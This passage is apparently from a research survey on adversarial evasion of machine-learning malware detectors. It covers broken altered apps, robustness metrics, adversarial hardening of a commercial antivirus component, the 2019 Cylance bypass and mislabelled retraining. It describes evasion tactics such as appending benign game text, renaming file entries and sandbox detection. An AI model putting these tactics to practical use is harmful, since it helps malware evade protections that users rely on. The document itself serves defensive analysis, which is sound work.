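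With only 50 apps per attack, these shares are rough. The 95% interval is 42% to 69% for AdvDroidZero and 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker. Scano and colleagues were also comparing their own attack with its rivals, on one phone and one version of Android. PK-Greedy depends on older development tools, so its apps might have done better on an older phone. Still, crashes at startup are hard to attribute to these limitations alone, and Scano and colleagues repaired PK-Greedy before evaluating it. They did not run apps from EvadeDroid, the other realistic attack that Bostani and colleagues used.

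Tests also need a baseline, because some malware doesn't work even before anyone edits it. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), only 90% of the original malicious apps passed the functionality test, partly because some had been written for older versions of Android. Over 80% passed after the attacks, so the attacks broke at most about 11% of the apps that had worked, not 20%. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures were apps that broke even when Scano and colleagues took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged. The edits didn't cause those two failures, although an attacker still couldn't have used the apps.

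Tests of defences have the same problem. *PAD* (2023), which introduced the hardened detector PAD-SMA, reports a check in which a program tapped at random on original and altered apps. The altered version behaved like the original for 65 of 89 apps (73%) from the DREBIN collection and 58 of 84 (69%) from a second collection. The rest, more than a quarter of the apps checked, may have been broken.

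On VirusTotal, an average of 27% of about 70 commercial scanners flagged each malicious app. DroidBreaker lowered that share to 13%, although signing the apps with a new certificate was enough to lower it to 22%.

### Why transplanted code breaks an app

A component of an app, such as a screen or a background service, depends on other code in the app, entries in the manifest and particular versions of libraries. Anyone who moves the component to another app has to bring these along, and automated tools have to guess which are needed. If a tool brings too little, the modified app refers to something that doesn't exist, and if it brings too much, the new parts can clash with what is already there.

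Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that their attack preserves behaviour by construction, because the inserted code sits behind a condition that is never true. But Android checks code when it loads it, so a fault can stop an app even if the faulty code never runs. After the first repair to PK-Greedy, the apps installed normally but crashed at startup, because the transplanted code contained malformed classes that Android wouldn't load.

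More added code means more that can go wrong. The repaired PK-Greedy changed 914 components per app on average, and DroidBreaker changed about nine.

### 80% success with half the samples broken

Suppose an attack alters 100 pieces of malware. The detector lets 80 of them through, and the experimenter reports a success rate of 80%. Somebody then runs the files and finds that 50 no longer work. If s is the share that evades detection and b the share that is broken, the share w that both evades and works must satisfy

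$$\max(0,\,s-b)\;\le\; w\;\le\;\min(s,\,1-b)$$

which here means between 30% and 50%. The exact figure depends on which samples broke:

| Broken samples | Working samples that evade | Success per 100 attempts | Success among the 50 working samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that evaded | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| 40 that evaded, 10 that were caught | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| 30 that evaded, 20 that were caught | 50 | 50% | 100% |

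In every row, 80% is far too high an estimate of how much usable malware an attacker would get from 100 attempts. Someone judging the detector wants to know how often it misses malware that works, and 80% could be too high, too low or exactly right as an estimate of that rate.

Scano and colleagues corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of apps that still worked (middle row). This lowers AdvDroidZero's success rate against the Drebin detector from 84% to just under half, and DroidBreaker's from 94% to 86%. The calculation assumes that broken and working apps evade detection equally often. That is doubtful, because malware that is hard to disguise needs more edits, which presumably break more apps.

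The correction also allows only one attempt per app. An attacker who tests the results could discard a broken app and try other edits. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of producing working, undetected malware, at least one of two attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Some apps break under any repackaging, though, so the gain from retrying would be smaller.

### Training on broken apps

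A detector trained on broken apps may learn to recognise the breakage. If the tool that modifies the apps always produces the same malformed classes, the detector can catch every adversarial example by checking for those classes, without learning anything about the malware. It would seem very robust in tests that used the same tool, but would lose that robustness as soon as an attacker fixed the tool. Models that learned to look for the string "Microsoft Windows" took a similar shortcut.

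Calculating feature vectors instead of building apps avoids the malformed classes, but the vectors may be wrong. PK-Greedy's estimates were 5.0 changed features per app against Drebin and 13.3 against SecSVM, but the finished apps averaged 20.7 and 26.6 because the estimates left out extra code that the transplantation tool copied in. If Bostani et al. and McFadden et al. also missed the features from this extra code when they calculated the effects of transplants, they trained and tested their detectors on vectors that differ from those of apps built with this tool.

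Broken training examples can still be useful, as they were when MalConv was trained on GreedyBlock's files. Lucas and colleagues tested that network on other attacks, whose files were meant to work, so learning to spot GreedyBlock's damage would not have helped it. This means only the test examples have to work. None of these studies trained one detector on broken apps and another on working versions of the same apps, so nobody has measured how much the breakage itself matters.

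### Testing on broken apps

Broken apps can make a detector look stronger or weaker than it is, and tests of the PK-Greedy attack illustrate both errors. The published code built only 4 of 100 apps against Drebin and none against SecSVM. Counting each failed build as a failed attack would have made SecSVM look perfectly robust. After the first repair, the attack evaded both detectors every time, which would have made them look worthless, but none of the 50 apps that Scano and colleagues tested would run.

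Counting broken apps as successful attacks can also hide the benefit of adversarial training. With no limit on changes, σ-binary fooled the undefended network every time and the MaxMA network 96.6% of the time, but the median number of changes rose from 4 to 30. If each change had a 2% chance of breaking the app, 92% of apps would still work after 4 changes (0.98⁴) and 55% after 30 (0.98³⁰). If every attack needed the median number of changes, the attacker would get working malware past the undefended network 92% of the time and past the MaxMA network 53% of the time (0.966 × 0.55). The 2% is invented, and careful edits like DroidBreaker's might break far fewer apps, but any risk that grows with the number of edits favours a detector that forces the attacker to make more of them.

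### Source code: tests that cover only part of a program

Source code is easier to check, because an edited program can be compiled and its tests run. Mahmud and colleagues took three Python projects with about 10,000 to 20,000 tests each, applied each type of edit wherever it fitted, and compared every test result with that of the original program. They point out that the tests' coverage limits this evidence.

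The functions in collections such as Devign usually won't compile outside their project, so Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked edits by eye. They applied 39 supposedly semantics-preserving transformations from four published toolsets, including Risse and Böhme's, to Devign functions and inspected up to about 20 results per transformation. They found that 23 of the 39 could change what the code did. One moved a variable's declaration into a loop, although a later loop still used the variable.

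Hort and colleagues rejected a transformation after a single error, so the 59% figure is not the share of altered functions that are wrong. Some errors came from unusual code that the original developers hadn't planned for, such as embedded assembly. At least one of Risse and Böhme's edits, inserting code that never runs, passed.

A faulty edit can do more harm to a vulnerability detector than broken malware does to a malware detector, because it can change the correct label. If the edit makes a secure function vulnerable, the detector is right to flag it, but the experimenter records a robustness failure. Adversarial training on that example would teach the detector to classify vulnerable code as secure.

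### Windows programs: files that break after one edit

Early Windows attack tools broke many files. *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports a test of an older toolkit, Gym-Malware, on 50 pieces of malware. After a single edit, only 37% of the altered files still behaved as before in a sandbox, an isolated system for observing programs. Three different edits each left exactly 11 of 47 files working, so the problem was probably how the toolkit rewrote files, not the edits themselves. A more careful implementation of most of the same edits kept 96% of files working.

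In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) tested single edits on 100 programs. They chose harmless programs because malware may behave differently once it detects a sandbox. When Gym-Malware added a section to each file, 4 programs still worked, compared with 75 for MAB-Malware and 98 for their own tool. MAB-Malware's other edits each left at least 90 working. An attack that combines several edits would presumably break more programs.

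Programs don't always behave the same way from one run to the next, which makes it harder to compare original and altered versions. *Tarallo* (2025) describes an attack on detectors that monitor running programs. It reports running each original and altered file five times and finding the same behaviour in 89% of cases, though some of the differences may have been random.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which introduced the MalGuise attack, tests whether altered files still work by comparing their sequences of system function calls with those of the originals. It runs each original twice to measure how much the sequence varies without any alteration. An altered file counts as working if it differs from its original by less than a threshold, which 99.5% of unaltered files meet when compared with themselves. By this measure, over 91% of MalGuise's files kept their behaviour, compared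 with 39% to 51% of those from an older attack called MMO. Lucas and colleagues corrected their tools before attacking MalConv, and MMO appears to be an earlier version of the attacks they used, so the low figure may not apply to their results.

The MalGuise test included only files that had already evaded detection. Multiplying the share that still worked by the attack's success rate therefore gives the rate of working, undetected malware, without assuming that broken and working files evade equally often. After retraining on MalGuise's files, MalConv still missed 51% of new ones. If about 92% of those worked, as in the test before retraining, about 47% of attempts got working malware past the retrained network.

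## A commercial antivirus component: hardening a detector for actual use

Researchers built nearly all the detectors described so far for experiments, so it is unclear how far the results apply to antivirus software that people use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues came closer to such software by hardening a type of network from the pipeline of a widely known commercial antivirus, which they don't name. McFadden and colleagues later extended the procedure to Android.

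### A report instead of a file

The network never reads the program file. A sandbox runs the program for 150 seconds and records what it does, and the network classifies a summary of that record. The summary has 13 lists:

- all the files the program touched, and those it read, wrote and deleted
- the same four lists for registry keys, which hold Windows settings
- the commands it executed and the system functions it looked up
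- the services it created and those it started
- its mutexes, which are named locks that programs use to coordinate

Each entry appears only once in a list, and the order doesn't matter. An average report has about 1,000 entries.

Bytes that never run do not appear in such a report, so the filler that helped malware evade MalConv would be useless here. Packed malware must also unpack itself before it can act, so its behaviour is easier to observe than its code.

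The network uses hierarchical multiple instance learning (HMIL), which can process structured text of any length. Every step from the text to the output is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate a gradient. But as with other program features, following the gradient usually leads to values that no working program would produce. A report can also grow without limit, because a program can add any number of entries to it.

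### Which edits are allowed

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore defined the attack as a set of edits to the report. The attacker may add entries to any list and replace entries in any list except the list of system functions, where a replacement could break the program. The attacker may not remove entries, since that would generally require rewriting the source code.

An edit also has to be consistent across the report. This invented example, with most lists left out, shows one renaming and one addition:

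| List | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files written | `C:\qzkvw.exe` | `C:\planner.exe` |
| Commands executed | `C:\qzkvw.exe` | `C:\planner.exe` |
| System functions | `WriteFile`, `Sleep` | `WriteFile`, `Sleep` |
| Mutexes | none | `blue` |

The malware writes a file and then runs it. If only the first line changed, the report would describe a program that runs a file it never wrote.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning attacker picks the type of edit, the list to change and the source of the new text, such as random characters or words common in harmless reports. It can also use an explanation tool to find the entries that affect the network's output most and replace them, if the rules allow it.

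All of these changes were made to the sandbox reports, not to the programs themselves. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues estimated that running every altered program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years per training session, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They also modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same substitutions while malware was running, and checked by hand in a few cases that the malware still worked. This is some evidence that the changes could be made in real malware, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Scano and colleagues' tests of finished apps.

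### Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining

The data consisted of 17,600 malicious programs from three families and 8,600 harmless ones. Each of the 15 rounds had three steps:

1. Train a new attacker from scratch against the current network.
2. Collect the altered reports it produces, with their correct labels.
3. Retrain the network for one pass on a mixture of ordinary and altered reports.

Starting with a new attacker each round is important because the previous round's attacker often failed completely against the retrained network. Testing with only that attacker would have made the network look safe, but a new attacker found other ways past it.

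The researchers plot the attack success rate by round, without exact values, and it falls gradually from a high level to almost zero. But the network's accuracy on the altered reports it had just trained to resist stayed near 100% throughout. A test on stored adversarial examples would therefore have suggested that the hardening was complete after the first round.

They hardened one network to separate malware from harmless programs and another to identify the malware family as well. For the final test, they trained another attacker and tested each network on reports that were not in its training data or the attacker's. The table gives percentages.

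| Task | Training | Attack success, up to 1,000 edits | Up to 2,000 edits | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 | 99.0 |
| Malicious or harmless | Gradient-based examples | 72.2 | 71.8 | 99.1 |
| Malicious or harmless | Permitted edits | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.1 |
| Malware family | Ordinary | 100 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
| Malware family | Gradient-based examples | 99.5 | 99.8 | 98.8 |
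| Malware family | Permitted edits | 0.0 | 0.5 | 98.8 |

These are very large improvements, and the budgets were generous, since the attacker could make as many edits as an average report has entries, or twice as many. The undefended networks often gave way after about ten. (In the family task, an attack counts as successful when the network's confidence in the correct family falls to 50% or less, so the network may still have recognised the program as malware.)

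The comparison with gradient-based training is less informative than it looks, because the networks in the third and sixth rows were trained against attackers that used the same edits and learning method as the final attacker. When Bostani and colleagues tested Android detectors against attacks not used in training, the detectors trained on gradient-based examples often did better.

Clean accuracy of 99.1% also doesn't determine the false positive rate. If the test reports had the same mixture of programs as the whole collection, that rate could be anything from zero to about 2.7%. The network might be usable in a product at 0.1%, but not at 2.7%.

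### A guarantee, and what it depends on

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also derive what they call p-robustness. The attacker receives a reward R of 1 if it evades the network within the permitted number of edits, and 0 if it doesn't. Its average reward is then simply its success rate. If π is the attacker's policy for choosing edits, the network's robustness is

$$p = 1-\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]$$

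If the best possible attacker succeeds 2% of the time, the network is robust with probability 98%. This is true almost by definition for any network and any fixed set of edits that keep the program working.

Nobody knows the best possible policy. A trained attacker can do no better than the best one, so its success rate only gives an upper limit on p. The measured 1.6% shows that p is at most 98.4%, and a measured 0% gives only the trivial limit of 100%. The measurement would be a guarantee only if we knew that the attacker's training had found the best policy. McFadden and colleagues' attacker, for example, improved with longer training. The smoothing certificates for raw-byte detectors don't have this problem.

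The other condition is that the attacker's abilities stay fixed. The list of edits leaves out anything that requires source code, although the attackers in the paper include malware writers, who have the source code. Malware can also recognise a sandbox and do nothing until it has left. This in effect removes entries from the report, which the rules forbid. The researchers hid some signs of the sandbox from the programs, but the retraining does not protect against this tactic. On Android, new edits had undone most of the benefit of hardening.

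### File names as clues

The explanation tool also showed what the network had relied on. In each report, it looks for a small set of entries that would score nearly the same on their own as the full report. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues counted how often these entries came from each list.

At first, the malware detection network relied disproportionately on files. These are a spurious cue because malware works just as well when its files are renamed. In one example, changing three file entries and adding a mutex made the network classify a malicious program as harmless.

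The original report in that example includes the program's file name, a long string of letters and digits that looks like an identifier assigned by a malware collection. If the harmless programs had ordinary names, the network could have learned to separate the classes by file name alone. The paper doesn't test this.

Over the 15 rounds, files became less important, while registry keys, system functions and, more surprisingly, executed commands became more important. In the family network, system functions became the most important list, as expected, because they are the only entries the attacker couldn't replace. The retrained network relies more on what this attacker couldn't change, which is an improvement but doesn't necessarily mean that it recognises malicious behaviour.

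### One check among many

A network like this is only one part of an antivirus product. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Defender antivirus, small models on the user's computer first classify a file within milliseconds. Other software on the computer monitors running programs, scans memory and emulates suspicious files. If a file is unknown, the computer sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers. The servers can apply larger networks, run the file in a sandbox and check the reputation of the file and related web addresses.

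An attack that fools one model may still fail against the product, because the product also runs other checks. How much those checks help depends on whether they share the model's weaknesses. Added text doesn't affect a reputation check, for example, but the same attack could fool two models that use the same features.

Extra checks can also add false alarms. If each of ten checks wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless files, a product that blocked every flagged file would block 1% of harmless files. Microsoft instead uses further models to combine many of the results into one decision, so a hardened component is useful only if it improves that decision. Tests of the component alone can't show whether it does.

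Real attackers also have fewer chances to practise than those in the HMIL experiments, where each attacker trained for between 20,000 and 300,000 steps with full access to the network. Someone attacking a cloud service has to send it files, and as Microsoft explained in a 2019 blog post, the company can observe those attempts and respond before the real attack begins. It can also change the model at any time, which makers must do anyway because of temporal drift.

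### The 2019 Cylance bypass

None of this prevented a serious failure in 2019. Researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber studied CylancePROTECT, an antivirus that relied heavily on machine learning, and found that its model was strongly biased in favour of one computer game. According to their summary in the AI Incident Database, when they added text from the game to malicious files, the model accepted all ten of the most common malware samples of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

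The bias may have been a side effect of avoiding false alarms. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public notice about the flaw, mentions unusual design choices meant to let the model whitelist programs. A model that has to recognise certain harmless programs reliably needs features that count as strong evidence that a program is harmless, and an attacker can copy those features.

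Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), disputed that the bypass was universal and said it affected one of several protective components. In Cylance's internal tests, the bypass succeeded 50% of the time. Within three days of the disclosure, the company had fixed its cloud service and announced an update for customers' computers. It had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the most easily manipulated features, but it didn't mention adversarial training.

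BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the testing company SE Labs then altered common malware with the same technique and some others, and that the updated product stopped every version. BlackBerry had requested the test, and its account doesn't give the number of files. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published text and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for manipulation. It advised customers not to depend on a single layer of protection.

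Microsoft had already deployed a more direct defense against this kind of attack. Since late 2018, Defender has included monotone models, which attackers can't evade by adding content to a file. Microsoft acknowledges that these models detect less malware overall, so it runs them alongside ordinary ones. On an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocked malware that no other model caught. This is evidence that the approach is useful in practice, although Microsoft gave no count of false alarms with the figure.

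### Success against an open classifier, and against commercial scanners

The attack on Cylance was designed specifically for it, but attacks designed for an open research model are often much less effective against commercial products. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five attack tools to alter Windows programs, and published 44,347 altered files sorted by malware family and 33,596 sorted by type.

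Their main target was EMBER, an openly available classifier from 2018 that combines decision trees and reads features such as a file's size, imports and text. After alteration, 98.4% of the malware that EMBER had originally detected in the family collection evaded it, as did 92.2% in the type collection. These rates reflect the best result from several tools, because the researchers kept at most one altered version of each file, chosen mainly by its EMBER score. EMBER was also a weak detector, catching only 42.1% of the original malware in the family collection, while its 2024 successor caught 97.6% and was much harder to evade.

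Košťál and Jureček also submitted files to VirusTotal. Some of its commercial scanners were highly vulnerable, but most of the ten leading products resisted well. The results appear only in charts, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine. Tools aimed at EMBER generally did worse against commercial scanners than tools aimed at other targets.

In an earlier result they cite, Kozák and colleagues' tool evaded EMBER 53.8% of the time, MalConv 11.4% and commercial scanners only 2.3% on average. It evaded the commercial scanners 11.7% of the time when it chose its edits at random, so learning to evade EMBER had apparently made it worse at evading other detectors.

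However, another tool, MalwareTotal, reportedly evaded two commercial products 92.6% and 98.5% of the time. Scanners on VirusTotal are also not always set up like the products customers use, which may have additional cloud checks. Nobody tested whether the altered files in the new collections still work, so some of the successes may be broken programs, as with the modified Android apps.

### Retraining with the wrong labels

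Altered malware that reaches a company can become training data. Košťál and Jureček tested what happens if some of it gets the wrong label. They trained new EMBER-type classifiers, added altered malware in amounts from 0.1% to 20% of the training data, and varied the share of it labelled harmless from none to all.

With ordinary training on the family collection, 26.1% of altered test files evaded the classifier. Adding correctly labelled altered files to the training data generally lowered that rate. Košťál and Jureček regard this as a form of adversarial training, though they had made the altered files against other classifiers and didn't run new attacks on the retrained classifiers. The same tools produced the altered files for both training and testing, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the tools' traces.

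Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When altered files labelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, or 500 files in a set of 100,000, the evasion rate rose to 92.8%. The classifier had probably learned to treat the same traces as a sign of harmless software. Its F1 on ordinary files stayed at 0.9960, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

Retraining can help even when some of the added files are mislabeled. In the family collection, it still helped when 10% of the added files had the wrong label, but did harm at 20%. In the more varied type collection, where 72.9% of altered files initially evaded the classifier, it still helped at 20%. These exact limits probably don't apply elsewhere. The family classifier in particular had learned a narrow task, and detected only 27.5% of the malware in the type collection.

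Companies and researchers often take labels from other scanners, so an altered file that evades those scanners gets the wrong label. Scano and colleagues' edits, for instance, roughly halved the number of scanners that flagged an Android app, enough to take many apps below the threshold that APIGraph uses for malware. Because the examples most worth training on are the most likely to be mislabelled, developers need another way to establish their true labels, such as recording which original file each one came from.

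Attackers may also corrupt the training data on purpose. *Protecting the Protector, Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, 2018) describes a 2017 case at Microsoft in which attackers guessed some of the main features that a model used and sent fake traffic to match them. Microsoft's team built additional models with other features, and together these models removed the fake traffic from the training data.

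### More malware caught, more false alarms

Retraining can make a detector unsuitable for use even when the labels are correct. *Phantomware* simulated the start of a new malware campaign, when a defender has only five samples of a family. A MalConv network trained on those five samples and plenty of malware from other families missed 60 of 570 newer samples across 57 families.

Rullo, the paper's author, then compared two ways to retrain the network's last layer for the families it had trouble with. One used altered executables from 11 attack methods. The other used 50 points in the network's internal feature space that don't correspond to any actual program. Rullo made these points by shifting the values for harmless programs towards those of the new family.

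The artificial points reduced the number of missed samples from 60 to 12. The altered executables did about as well for most families but worse for five, and they took 655 minutes per family to generate, compared with about six for the artificial points. As with GreedyBlock, the training examples didn't need to be working programs.

But the false positive rate, which had been below 1%, rose to between 1% and 8% with the artificial points, and exceeded 10% for three families with the altered executables. Out of 10,000 harmless programs, the original network would have flagged fewer than 100, and the one retrained with the artificial points between 100 and 800, which is too many for any antivirus in actual use. Lowering the original network's detection threshold would also catch more malware and raise more false alarms. Without a comparison with that simpler change, or results at a fixed false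 positive rate, it is unclear how much the network had learned about the new families.

The retrained network also detected 96% of 1,961 files altered to fool the original network. Rullo didn't run new attacks against the retrained network, so it may still be vulnerable to them. The HMIL network was similarly accurate on old attacks while new ones still got through.

### What antivirus makers have published

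Several companies report training on adversarial examples. CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* describes a system that can quickly generate millions of altered files to make the company's classifiers more robust. The alterations include, for instance, adding a megabyte of random English words or sections of clean code. Trend Micro's *Adversarial Sample Generation* also recommends retraining on many modified malware samples.

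Kaspersky attacked one of its own models with altered malware. Most of the malware evaded the model, even though the attackers knew only which features it used, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Kaspersky says on its *Artificial intelligence* page that such weaknesses are hard to fix and that there is no universal protection yet.

There appear to be no public measurements of how much adversarial training has improved a complete antivirus product. CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* reports that a modified training method made a network more resistant to added text. But the experiment used the open EMBER data, and the company warns that the results have no bearing on the models in its products.
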